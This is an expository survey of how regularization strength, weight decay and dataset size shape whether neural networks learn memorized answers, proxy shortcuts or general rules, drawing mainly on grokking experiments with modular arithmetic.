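# Regularization strength and which of several fitting solutions a neural network learns

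## Why one training set admits several solutions, and which training settings are in question

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, most of which are weights on the connections between its units (neurons). Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs match a set of examples. For most training sets, many combinations of weights achieve this, and they can behave quite differently on other inputs. Regularization refers to measures that favor some of these combinations over others, typically by penalizing large weights or adding noise during training. The strength of regularization affects which combination training reaches, as do other choices such as the amount of data or the size of each training step.

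*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) uses a version of the task of classifying images as waterbirds or landbirds. In its training images, waterbirds appear only over water and landbirds only over land, so at least two rules always give the right label, one based on the bird and one based on the background. Both rules have 100% training accuracy, so training accuracy doesn't indicate which one the network has learned. The network's label for an image of a waterbird in a forest does, because the two rules label that image differently.

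| Image | In the training set | Answer from the bird | Answer from the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird over water | yes | waterbird | waterbird |
| Landbird over land | yes | landbird | landbird |
| Waterbird over land | no | waterbird | landbird |
| Landbird over water | no | landbird | waterbird |

A counterexample is an input on which the two rules give different answers. On a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations, a rule that uses only the background scores 50% overall and 0% on the mismatched images, so researchers often report accuracy on the worst group as well as the average.

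The loss, L(w), measures how far the outputs of a network with weights w are from the desired outputs on the training examples, and training lowers it. A fitting solution is a choice of weights that gets the training data right. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) defines the solution set as all weights with zero loss or, in practice, with a loss below a small threshold. Suppose the training images contain only red circles and blue squares. Some weights classify every possible image by color, and others classify every possible image by shape. No weights can do both, because the two rules give different answers for a red square, but both kinds fit the training images. The solution set for several examples is the intersection of the sets for each example, so more data can remove solutions but never add them. A thousand more red circles would remove neither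 the color rule nor the shape rule, while one red square labeled by shape is in principle enough to remove the color rule.

Some differences between fitting solutions are trivial. For example, swapping two neurons together with all their connections changes the weights but not the function. Solutions differ in kind if they compute the answers differently, even when the answers are the same. A circuit is the part of a network that carries out one identifiable computation. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) recounts that earlier researchers reported two distinct circuits, nicknamed the Clock and the Pizza, for a single arithmetic task. One network may contain several circuits, which differ in efficiency, meaning how large an output score they produce for a given size of weights.

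The intended solution is the fitting solution that uses the rule or goal the designers wanted. A proxy solution fits the data using something that merely correlates with that rule or goal in training. In the bird example, the bird's appearance is the core feature, the property that determines the label, and the background is a spurious feature, which only correlates with the label in training. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) gives a formal definition in which, once the core feature is known, the spurious feature still carries information about the label in training but carries none in deployment. This definition is narrower than common usage. It excludes the bird example because the bird alone determines the label, so the background adds no information even in training.

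The discrepancy matters because it separates cases where the intended rule and the proxy fit equally well from cases where the proxy fits better. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show, so a rule that uses the ink can predict the training labels better than any rule that ignores it, including the intended one. In the bird example, the intended rule fits exactly as well as the proxy. D'Amour and colleagues use the term underspecification for cases like the birds, where a training procedure could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Seemingly arbitrary choices, such as the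 random seed or the schedule of step sizes, can determine which one it returns.

### Memorizing and proxies are separate problems

A network can also fit the bird images by memorizing an answer for each one, but it then fails on new photographs, even those with matching backgrounds. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sort decision rules by the tests they pass. Memorized answers work only on the training data. A shortcut, their word for a proxy solution, also works on new examples drawn at random from the same source. Only the intended solution still works when the source changes. Their toy data set consists of stars and moons, with each shape confined to its own two corners of the picture. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (moons are smaller than stars) all separate the classes, so testing on similar pictures cannot distinguish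 the three rules.

The background rule generalizes perfectly to new images of the same kind, so a training setting that favors general rules over stored answers may do nothing to stop the network from learning a proxy. If the background is easier to detect, the setting could even make that more likely.

The same ambiguity arises with goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a video game in which the reward comes from reaching a coin that is always at the right-hand end of the level. Going for the coin and going to the end of the level therefore earn the same reward during training. When the coin is somewhere else, the two goals call for different behavior. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent still moves competently through the new level but heads for the wrong target.

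### The training settings

A training setting is a quantity that developers choose before or during training. The amount of data is one. To explain the others it helps to have the basic update rule, in which each step moves the weights a short way down the slope of the loss:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here ∇L(w) is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In practice each step estimates the gradient from a random subset of the training examples. The batch size is the number of examples in that subset, and smaller batches give noisier estimates. Dropout switches off each unit with probability q at every training step, so the remaining units have to produce the answer. All units are on when the trained network is used. Early stopping ends training before the loss reaches its minimum, usually when accuracy on held-out data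 stops improving.

Weight decay adds a pull of every weight towards zero, of strength λ:

w ← (1 − ηλ) w − η ∇L(w)

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) used η = 0.001 and λ = 1 for most of their experiments. At these values, weight decay removes a thousandth of every weight at each step, so a weight with no gradient would halve in about 700 steps. A weight keeps its size only where the loss gradient offsets this shrinkage, which in the rule above happens when ∇L(w) = −λw.

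Values of λ are not directly comparable between papers because papers define the shrinking factor differently. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, write it as (1 − λ), without the learning rate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, multiply λ by the learning rate, as above. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) also multiplies by the learning rate and gives 0.01 as a common value of λ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) does the same and gives 0.1 for large language models.

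An L2 penalty adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The gradient of this term is λw, so under plain gradient descent the penalty gives the same update as weight decay. The two differ under optimizers that rescale the gradient, notably Adam. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and moves the weight by η · m / (√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Adam therefore moves weights with consistently large gradients about as far as weights with small ones.

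What matters is whether the pull towards zero goes through this rescaling. With an L2 penalty it does, because Adam computes both averages from the combined gradient:

g = ∇L(w) + λw, then w ← w − η · m(g) / (√v(g) + ε)

Decoupled weight decay, the version that Loshchilov and Hutter proposed under the name AdamW, computes the averages from the loss alone and applies the pull separately:

w ← w − η · m(∇L) / (√v(∇L) + ε) − ηλw

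If two weights both equal 0.5 and λ = 0.001, the penalty term λw is 0.0005 for each. Suppose the typical loss gradient is 1 for the first weight and 0.01 for the second. Adam with an L2 penalty divides the penalty term by √v, so the penalty shrinks the first weight by about 0.0005η per step and the second by about 0.05η, a hundred times as much. AdamW's weight decay shrinks both by 0.0005η.

Software libraries have often called both versions "weight decay", so readers need to check which one a study used. For example, *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) uses Adam with an L2 penalty as its reference, whereas Power and colleagues mostly used AdamW on closely related tasks. The difference matters for how many neurons remain in use, because an L2 penalty under Adam most strongly shrinks weights that receive little gradient.

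Weight decay can also affect training without restricting the function the network computes. Many image networks use batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard spread, so halving all the layer's weights leaves the network's answers unchanged. Zhang and colleagues point out that smaller weights in such a layer mean a higher effective learning rate, roughly proportional to η/‖w‖², where η is the learning rate and ‖w‖ is the norm of the layer's weights. What looks like a penalty on complicated solutions may therefore be an effect of the learning rate.

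### Breaking ties and giving up fit

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) gives a small example. A model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained only on 1 + 1 = 2. Every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fits this perfectly. The pair (0, 2) fits, but it just doubles the second number and would answer 6 for 1 + 3. The pair (1, 1) also fits, and it performs real addition. Its squared weights sum to 2, the lowest of any fitting pair, compared with 4 for (0, 2). Since all fitting pairs have the same loss, even a very weak penalty on squared weights favors addition.

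A stronger penalty trades fit for smaller weights. Minimizing (w₁ + w₂ − 2)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²) gives w₁ = w₂ = 2/(2 + λ), so the model's output for 1 + 1 is 1.99 when λ is 0.01, 1.82 when λ is 0.2, and 1 when λ is 2. Strong regularization often works this way, and the result may not be a fitting solution. In classification, training accuracy can stay at 100% for a while even as the loss rises, because a network can become less confident without changing any of its labels.

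Weight decay acts purely as a tie-breaker between equally good fits only in the limit as its strength, λ, approaches zero, and it then acts slowly. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove under certain regularity conditions that training in this limit has two phases. The weights first go where they would have gone without weight decay. Then, after a time of order 1/λ, training drifts among equally good fits towards those with smaller weights. Halving λ should therefore roughly double the time before this drift. The drift stays within the connected set of solutions that training reached first, so the final solution still depends on the starting point.

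The proof also doesn't show that the solution with smaller weights is the intended one. In Musat's example the intended solution, addition, happens to have smaller weights, but there is no general reason why a bird rule should need smaller weights than a background rule. And where the proxy predicts the training labels better than the intended rule does, as with the surgical ink, a penalty could favor the intended rule only by making the network fit those labels less well.

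### Modular addition and four effects of a setting

Much of the detailed evidence on these questions comes from modular addition, where (a + b) mod p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. For p = 97, there are 97² = 9,409 questions and 97 possible answers. Researchers train a network on some of the questions and test it on the rest. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses 1,882 for training and 7,527 for testing. Power and colleagues present each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the network isn't given its numerical meaning and can succeed on unseen questions only by learning the structure of the addition table. The task is convenient because researchers can check every possible input and, with some effort, work out the network's general method from its weights. However, the task has no built-in proxy, so it provides direct evidence about whether networks memorize or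 generalize, but evidence only by analogy about whether they learn a proxy or the intended solution.

Grokking occurs when a network starts to perform well on unseen data long after it has fitted the training data. In modular addition, test accuracy can stay near chance for thousands of steps and then climb steeply while training accuracy hardly changes.

A change in a training setting can have four different effects on such a task, and a reported "effect of regularization" may be any of them:

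1. It can change which solution wins, so that the final network uses a different rule. Establishing this takes inputs on which the rules give different answers, or an inspection of the weights.
2. It can change the mixture. A memorizing circuit and a general circuit can exist side by side in one network, both contributing to the same output scores, and a setting may shift the balance between them without removing either.
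3. It can change how soon a solution appears. If every run ends after the same number of steps, a slow run looks just like a run that would never have generalized. Early stopping can turn a difference in timing into a difference in solution.
4. It can change how many neurons take part. Sager and colleagues separate the procedure that a network computes from the neurons that carry it out. The same procedure can occupy nearly a whole layer or a fraction of it, with little or no difference in test accuracy.

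## Why weight decay and data size can favor a general rule over memorized answers

When networks grok modular addition, they seem to memorize the training answers first and learn a general method much later. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) attribute this change to the size of the weights each solution needs. They argue that weight decay favors the circuit that produces larger output scores from smaller weights, and that this is the general circuit when there is enough training data.

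### Two opposing pressures on the weights

The networks in these experiments give every possible answer a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability, averaged over the training examples. It can keep falling after the network gets every training example right, because multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 then makes the correct answers more probable. With two possible answers, for instance, the loss is 0.127 when the correct logit leads by 2 and 0.018 when it leads by 4.

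Larger logits generally require larger weights, which weight decay opposes. Varma and colleagues combine the two pressures in one loss, where L_CE is the cross-entropy:

L(w) = L_CE(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

This formula treats weight decay as an L2 penalty. Their experiments used AdamW, so it only approximates what they trained.

Suppose a network contains a memorizing circuit and a general circuit that both give the right answers on the training examples. Their logits add, so the cross-entropy depends only on the sum. If the general circuit needs smaller weights to produce the same logit, shifting some of the output from the memorizing circuit to the general one leaves the cross-entropy unchanged and lowers the weight decay penalty. Gradient descent can therefore keep strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorizing one long after training accuracy has reached 100%.

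Varma and colleagues give three conditions that together suffice for grokking:

1. Generalization: the general circuit works on unseen data and the memorizing circuit does not.
2. Efficiency: the general circuit needs smaller weights to reach the same training loss.
3. Speed: the general circuit develops more slowly.

They checked this with a simulation in which each circuit was a fixed table of answers with an adjustable multiplier. In the first run, the general circuit had a weight norm of 1 and started slowly, while the memorizing circuit had a norm of 2. Test loss fell long after training loss. When they raised the general circuit's norm to 4, test loss stayed high. When both circuits developed at the same speed, test loss fell together with training loss. In the simulation, efficiency therefore determined whether test loss fell, and the difference in speed caused the delay.

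Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested the speed condition in real networks. They timed how long small transformers took to fit random labels, which a network can only memorize, and how long they took to generalize on modular division. Smaller models often generalized without delay even when they had enough capacity to memorize the training set. Consistent delays began near, but not exactly at, the model size where memorizing became faster than generalizing. Their fitted curve also suggests that more data slows memorizing, from about 37 epochs (passes through the training data) when the examples would fill a tenth of the model's capacity to about 3,100 when they would fill half.

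### Why memorizing costs more with each example

When researchers add an example to a training set, the network needs larger weights to fit it only if it doesn't already answer it correctly. The general circuit gets every new example right, so the size of the weights it needs doesn't depend on the number of examples, D. The memorizing circuit has to store something for nearly every new example, so it needs larger weights as D grows.

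Storing a handful of answers should take smaller weights than building a general method. Varma and colleagues therefore expect a critical dataset size at which memorizing and the general method are equally efficient. Weight decay favors memorizing below that size and the general method above it. They note that some tasks may have so few possible inputs that even a dataset containing all of them is smaller than the critical size.

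The general method in their networks uses trigonometry. The network represents each number as an angle, like an hour on a clock face with 113 hours. It combines the two angles and gives the highest logit to the answer whose angle matches the result. The same few rotations work for all 12,769 pairs.

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) gives this idea a mathematical basis for two-layer networks. For addition modulo M, 2M − 2 hidden units are enough for the general solution, while storing each pair in its own unit takes M². With M = 113, the general solution needs no more than 224 units, compared with 12,769 for memorization. The number of units is not the same measure as weight norm, but the general solution is smaller by this measure too.

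Tian also proves that on the order of M log M random examples are enough to keep the general features stable during training. The full table has M² entries, so the fraction needed shrinks as M grows, and Tian's experiments follow this pattern. With too little data, training can settle on features that store answers. Tian's analysis therefore also gives a critical amount of data, but derives it from the stability of features rather than from comparing weight norms.

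### A worked example

The numbers here are an illustration, not measurements. Let g be the part of the correct logit that the general circuit supplies, and m the part that the memorizing circuit supplies. Suppose that the squared weights cost 2g² for the general circuit and 0.002D·m² for the memorizing one. The network needs some total logit, g + m, and the penalty favors the cheapest way to reach it:

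minimize 2g² + 0.002D·m² with g + m fixed

At the minimum of the loss, increasing the logit slightly adds the same weight penalty whichever circuit supplies the increase. This means 4g = 0.004D·m, so g/m = D/1,000, where g and m are the logits from the general and memorizing circuits and D is the number of training examples. The two circuits contribute equally at the critical size of 1,000 examples, and the general circuit contributes more above it.

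| Training examples (D) | Cost of a logit of 1 from the general circuit | Cost of a logit of 1 from the memorizing circuit | General circuit's share of the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2 | 0.5 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 2 | 8 | 80% |

Even at 4,000 examples, the memorizing circuit still supplies part of the logit. The weight decay penalty grows with the square of each circuit's contribution, so a small contribution adds little to it. The penalty for a logit of 1 is 2 when the general circuit supplies all of it, but only 1.6 when the memorizing circuit supplies a fifth.

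The strength of weight decay, λ, multiplies both weight penalties equally, so it cancels out of the ratio, but it does change the total logit. With 113 possible answers and 4,000 examples, the total logit that minimizes the combined loss is about 9.0 when λ is 0.001 and 6.8 when λ is 0.01. The general circuit supplies 80% of that total in both cases.

A gradual change in the shares can produce a sudden change in accuracy. On an unseen pair, the general circuit supports the right answer, while the memorizing circuit in the simulation by Varma and colleagues supports a wrong one, so the network is right whenever g is larger than m. In this example, accuracy on unseen pairs would jump from 0% to 100% as D passed 1,000, even though the general circuit's share would only rise from just under half to just over half. A sharp jump in test accuracy therefore does not by itself show that one circuit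 has replaced the other.

### When one circuit takes over completely

Whether the result is a mixture depends on how fast the cost grows with a circuit's output. In a network with κ layers, ReLU activations (which set negative values to zero) and no bias terms, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the outputs by c^κ. Varma and colleagues therefore model the squared-norm cost of a circuit with output s as s^(2/κ)·P², where P is the norm that it needs for an output of 1. The worked example uses κ = 1. Assuming that all the circuits give identical logits on the training data, they prove the following about the weights with the lowest combined loss:

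- If κ is below 2, every circuit keeps a share, in proportion to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)).
- If κ is 2 or more, only the most efficient circuit remains.

When κ is below 2, each additional unit of logit from the same circuit adds more to the weight decay penalty than the last, so spreading the output over several circuits keeps the penalty lower. Above 2, each additional unit adds less than the last, so concentrating the output in one circuit keeps the penalty lower. At exactly 2, each unit from a given circuit adds the same amount, so the circuit with the smaller penalty per unit produces all of the output. With 4,000 examples in the worked example, the general circuit's share would be 80% for κ = 1, 98% for κ = 1.5 and 100% for κ = 2. The value of λ does not affect these shares.

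The theorem identifies the best weights, but training may not reach them. When κ is above 2, the first small contribution from a new circuit adds the most to the weight-decay penalty for its size, so a network could remain stuck with a memorizing circuit even if a general one would have a smaller total penalty. The researchers do not claim to know which case describes a real transformer, and looked to experiments instead.

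### Testing the account

Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, usually with λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.001. They isolated memorization by training networks on random labels, and isolated the general method by using large training sets and checking that more than 95% of the size of the logits came from the trigonometric method. The memorizing networks needed larger weights to reach a given logit as D increased. The general networks needed weights of about the same size at every D, as the account implies. However, results varied considerably with the random seed, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than the general ones, so the critical size differs from run to run.

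In the most striking test of this account, researchers trained networks on the complete addition table and then continued training on only part of it. If the part was large enough, test accuracy stayed high. Below a certain size, test accuracy fell sharply to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%, an effect they call ungrokking. The researchers had only removed examples, so new material can't have overwritten the old. The drop occurred at almost the same size for different strengths of weight decay (λ). Nine other tasks also produced ungrokking, and the transition point was independent of λ in most of them. This is good evidence for the account because the researchers predicted both ungrokking and its independence from λ before they looked for them.

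The evidence for stable mixtures is weaker. Near the critical size, a network might end with two circuits of similar strength and middling test accuracy, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. They ran 10 random seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly ended in this state, including one with a test accuracy of 83%. Many others were in it only temporarily. One run with 1,532 examples stayed at about 55% test accuracy for ten million epochs and then rose to 100%. They suspect that many of the 6 would also have generalized fully with more training, so those mixtures may not be stable.

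The critical size also depends on where training starts. Networks trained from a random start reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples, while networks that had already learned the general method reached it with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues therefore call a single critical size an oversimplification. Runs that began with the general circuit ended with lower training loss than runs from a random start, which means the latter had not found the best available solution. Between these dataset sizes, a network's training history can affect which solution it learns as much as the data and the penalty do.

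### What the strength of weight decay changes

In these experiments, then, the presence of weight decay and the amount of data largely determine which circuit dominates, while the strength of weight decay mainly sets how long the change takes. Halving λ halves the rate at which surplus weight disappears. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derive a formula for the delay between memorizing and generalizing:

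delay ∝ (1 / ηλ) · log(‖w_mem‖² / ‖w_gen‖²)

Here w_mem and w_gen are the weights just after memorizing and after generalizing. If weight decay acted alone with ηλ = 0.001, the squared norm would take about 1,000 steps to fall by a factor of 7.5 and 1,700 to fall by a factor of 28.5, the two ends of the measured range. The difference in norm between the solutions therefore affects the delay less than λ does. Across 293 training runs, the delay was inversely proportional to λ. This agrees with Boursier and colleagues' proof that the time is of order 1/λ when weight decay is weak. In a weight-decay sweep in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), networks grokked addition after about 13,000 steps at λ = 1 and 98,000 at λ = 0.1, but never at λ = 0.

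An intervention on the weight norm by the group behind the delay formula gives more direct evidence. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) first recorded the norm at which freely trained networks generalized. They then rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a fixed value between 0.85 and 1.15 times that level. The networks generalized at every norm in this range, but each 10% increase in the norm roughly doubled the time they took to do so.

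Pracher, de Jong and colleagues point out in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) that delays proportional to 1/(ηλ) also occur in linear models whose features never change, so these timings don't show that two circuits are competing. The ungrokking result is more specific evidence of competition because it concerns the final outcome.

The claim that strength affects only speed also has limits. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports that, with the data held fixed, 20% of very small networks grokked with no weight decay, 27% at 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and none at 1.0. Some of the increase up to 0.1 could be due to slow runs that ended too early. At 1.0, weight decay was strong enough to stop the networks from learning. The theorem about shares doesn't cover this case because it assumes that both circuits fit the training data. Weight decay and data also interact below 1.0, and *Quantifying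 the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) finds that larger datasets partly substitute for strong weight decay.

Near the critical dataset size, the learning rate can also affect which solution a network learns. With 3,225 examples of addition modulo 127, Tian found general solutions at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 but memorized ones at 0.005.

### Grokking without weight decay

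The main objection to Varma and colleagues' explanation is that networks sometimes grok without weight decay. They say this makes the explanation incomplete but not wrong. They speculate that gradient descent itself also favors efficient circuits, though more weakly, and that the speed of the change from memorizing to generalizing depends on the sum of the two effects. This would explain why grokking slows down as weight decay decreases but doesn't always disappear. They didn't test this idea.

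In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that rounding error is one reason grokking often fails without weight decay. After a network has fitted its training data, it can keep lowering the cross-entropy just by scaling up its logits. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds 1 + x to 1 when x is below about 10⁻⁷, so once the correct logit leads the others by about 16, the computed loss is exactly zero and the part of the gradient that comes from the correct answer vanishes. Learning then stops, sometimes before test accuracy has improved.

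Prieto and colleagues replaced the softmax with a function that grows linearly instead of exponentially for positive logits. Networks trained on 40% of the pairs modulo 113 then grokked without weight decay or any other regularization, while their weight norms increased substantially. In a separate experiment, they removed the part of each update that only scales the weights up or down, and networks generalized without the usual delay, in one case within 400 steps. They conclude that weight decay helps mainly by preventing this scaling and the rounding errors that follow.

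Prieto and colleagues' results refute the idea that weight decay or a shrinking norm is necessary for grokking. They are weaker evidence against the efficiency explanation, because a circuit's logit and norm can both grow while the ratio of logit to norm rises. Prieto and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, for a broad class of networks, gradient descent without weight decay keeps increasing the correct logit's lead relative to the size of the weights. This tendency is close to the built-in preference that Varma and colleagues proposed, and rounding errors would stop it early. The two accounts may therefore be compatible, although they differ on the main role of weight decay.

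*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) raises the question of whether a smaller weight norm leads to a general solution or a general solution allows the norm to shrink without loss of accuracy. It identifies the effective learning rate, which rises as the weights shrink, as the important quantity. Weight decay could therefore speed up generalization without favoring efficient circuits. This could explain the timing results, but not obviously why a network loses a general solution when researchers remove data.

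Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, challenge the idea of a critical data size. They used distillation, in which a student network learns to match a teacher's output probabilities. The teacher had already grokked arithmetic modulo 113, and the student learned arithmetic modulo 107 from 20% of the pairs. The student failed to generalize in 30,000 iterations without the teacher, but generalized quickly with it, even without weight decay and while its weight norm rose.

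This result is compatible with a critical dataset size for training on labels alone, because the teacher gives the student information that the labels don't contain. It does show that the number of examples isn't the only property of the data that matters. Singh and colleagues' threshold of about 25% of the pairs may also partly reflect how long they trained, since a run by Varma and colleagues generalized with 12% (1,532 examples) after about 18 million epochs.

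The account also leaves some late changes unexplained. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks that stopped generalizing after about ten million steps without weight decay, although their training set stayed the same. This is a separate phenomenon from ungrokking, which requires a smaller dataset.

### How far the account reaches

Theories that don't rely on weight norm can also predict a critical dataset size. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) compares solutions by how many nearby weight settings fit almost equally well. Its theory increasingly favors the solution with more such neighbors as the number of examples grows, and the favored solution can switch suddenly at a critical sample size. The measurements of norm against dataset size D are therefore more specific evidence for the efficiency account than the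 existence of a threshold is.

A network can also improve late in training without fitting its training data better. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained networks whose accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90% while the training cross-entropy varied by less than 8%. In a one-block transformer, the cross-entropy even increased as the network generalized. Flat cross-entropy alone is consistent with the efficiency account, because the penalty term in the combined loss can still fall. However, the experiments used fixed-length updates, which don't follow the slope of the combined loss, so they don't directly test the efficiency account.

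The clean division into two circuits may also be specific to small algorithmic tasks. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that researchers have produced grokking on other kinds of data only by starting with weights much larger than usual. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that transformers follow the same reasoning paths before and after grokking, and that grokking only integrates memorized facts into those paths. Varma and colleagues themselves expect language models to contain many circuits that vary widely in speed and efficiency, with no sharp gap between memorizing and general ones.

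Their argument about data also implies that more data may not prevent a network from learning a proxy, such as identifying birds by their background. A large dataset can make memorizing require much larger weights without increasing the weights needed for the background rule. Only counterexamples increase those, because the network has to memorize each one as an exception.

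## What happens when weight decay is varied on small arithmetic tasks

Researchers who vary the strength of weight decay, λ, often find sharp boundaries between values at which networks generalize and values at which they only memorize or fail to learn. If memorizing and general circuits compete on efficiency, however, changing λ should mainly change how soon a network generalizes. The boundary at low λ fits this prediction, because where it falls depends largely on when the researchers stopped training. At high λ, weight decay does change the final result, usually by preventing the network from fitting its training data.

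### A map of 7,560 networks

Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 networks on addition modulo 23, one for every combination of 84 learning rates (from 0.1 to 100) and 90 values of λ, the strength of the L2 penalty (from 0.000005 to 0.002). Each network had one hidden layer of 256 units and learned from 368 of the 529 possible pairs. All the networks started with the same random weights and trained for 24,000 steps with plain gradient descent. The researchers sorted them into four outcomes using a 90% accuracy threshold.

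| Outcome | Definition | η in one example | λ in that example | ηλ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | Above 90% on training pairs at the end, but not on unseen pairs | 0.87 | 0.000033 | 0.000029 |
| Grokking | Above 90% on both at the end | 2.36 | 0.00012 | 0.00028 |
| Forgetting | Above 90% on training pairs at some point, but not at the end | 1.43 | 0.00125 | 0.0018 |
| No fitting | Never above 90% on training pairs | 28.7 | 0.00019 | 0.0054 |

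"Grokking" here covers every network that ended up generalizing, with or without a delay. In the forgetting example, the network's training accuracy reached 95% and then fell to 20%.

The outcomes form distinct regions on the map. For weak decay, the boundary between memorization and grokking roughly follows ηλ = 0.00011, so a network with half the weight decay needs about twice the learning rate to generalize within 24,000 steps. Networks with λ above about 0.0008 generally ended with low training accuracy, and learning rates above about 19 were unstable even with little weight decay. Each point is a single run from the same starting weights, so the map doesn't show how much the boundaries vary between random seeds.

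### Weak weight decay and unfinished runs

With no gradient from the loss, weight decay halves a weight in about 0.693/(ηλ) steps. At η = 0.001, this takes 693 steps when λ = 1 and 69,300 steps when λ = 0.01. In 50,000 steps, weight decay alone could therefore halve the weights 72 times at λ = 1 but not once at λ = 0.01, so training both settings for the same number of steps can make for a very unequal comparison. These figures can't be used to predict when a network will generalize, because in real training the loss gradient also changes the weights.

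The experiments in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* largely avoid this problem because runs with weaker decay lasted longer, from 30,000 steps at λ = 1 to 250,000 at λ = 0.1. Small transformers learned addition and multiplication modulo 97 together, using AdamW with η = 0.001 and three random seeds for each λ. The last column below shows how the average run would have looked if all training had stopped at 30,000 steps.

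| λ | Steps for weight decay alone to halve the weights | Average steps to generalize on addition | Apparent outcome at 30,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 693 | 13,333 | generalizes |
| 0.5 | 1,386 | 16,267 | generalizes |
| 0.3 | 2,310 | 28,467 | generalizes |
| 0.2 | 3,466 | 45,167 | memorizes |
| 0.1 | 6,931 | 97,967 | memorizes |
| 0 | never | none generalized | memorizes |

Every run with a nonzero λ generalized given enough time, but stopping at 30,000 steps would have suggested a threshold for generalization between λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.3, and stopping at 60,000 would have suggested one between 0.1 and 0.2. The number of steps needed to generalize was close to inversely proportional to λ between 0.1 and 0.5, but doubling λ from 0.5 to 1 reduced it by only about 3,000. The runs at λ = 0 are harder to interpret because they might have generalized eventually, or rounding errors might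 have stopped them from learning.

The same reasoning explains much of the "narrow" useful range of weight decay in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*. The study trained four-layer networks without attention on addition modulo 97 for up to 400,000 steps, using gradient descent with momentum. The delay between memorizing and generalizing averaged about 25,000 steps at λ = 0.001, 45,000 at 0.0005 and 220,000 at 0.0001. If the delay kept growing in inverse proportion to λ, it would be about 500,000 steps at 0.00005 and 2.5 million at 0.00001. In the experiment, one of three networks generalized at 0.00005, after a delay of 388,000 steps, and none did at 0.00001. The failures at weak decay are therefore about what we would expect if slow runs were stopped too early.

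The same study also measured the root-mean-square weight of networks when they generalized. In five networks of equal width, it was between 0.016 and 0.025, although λ ranged from 0.0005 to 5 and the networks used different optimizers and architectures. This fits the idea that λ mainly controls how quickly a network reaches the weights at which it generalizes, though each measurement comes from a single run.

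Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, trained 210 transformers on addition modulo 97 with AdamW, using 13 values of weight decay (λ). From a fitted curve, Verma estimated that half the runs generalize at λ = 0.0158, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.011 to 0.020. This threshold applies to a fixed training length. The time to generalize fell from 1,090 epochs at λ = 0.1 to 83 at λ = 2, so longer runs would presumably lower the threshold.

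Verma trained each network for 10,000 epochs (90,000 to 100,000 steps) in a further 280 runs on four arithmetic operations. The smaller of two transformer sizes had a weight decay threshold of 0.0077. At that value, weight decay alone would take about 90,000 steps to halve the weights, which is close to the length of the run. But networks without attention had a threshold of 0.051 on addition after the same number of epochs, so the threshold doesn't depend only on run length.

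Pracher and colleagues' results on transformers suggest the same thing. They trained 1,890 one-block transformers for 60,000 steps and found the boundary between memorization and grokking near ηλ = 0.000017. The typical successful run reached 80% accuracy on unseen pairs after 0.92/(ηλ) steps, which at the boundary is about 54,500 steps, just before training ended. Many networks on the memorizing side may therefore have needed only a little more training to generalize. The researchers' theory also predicts that the boundary moves to smaller ηλ with more training steps, but they didn't extend the runs to check.

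### Where stronger weight decay changes the outcome

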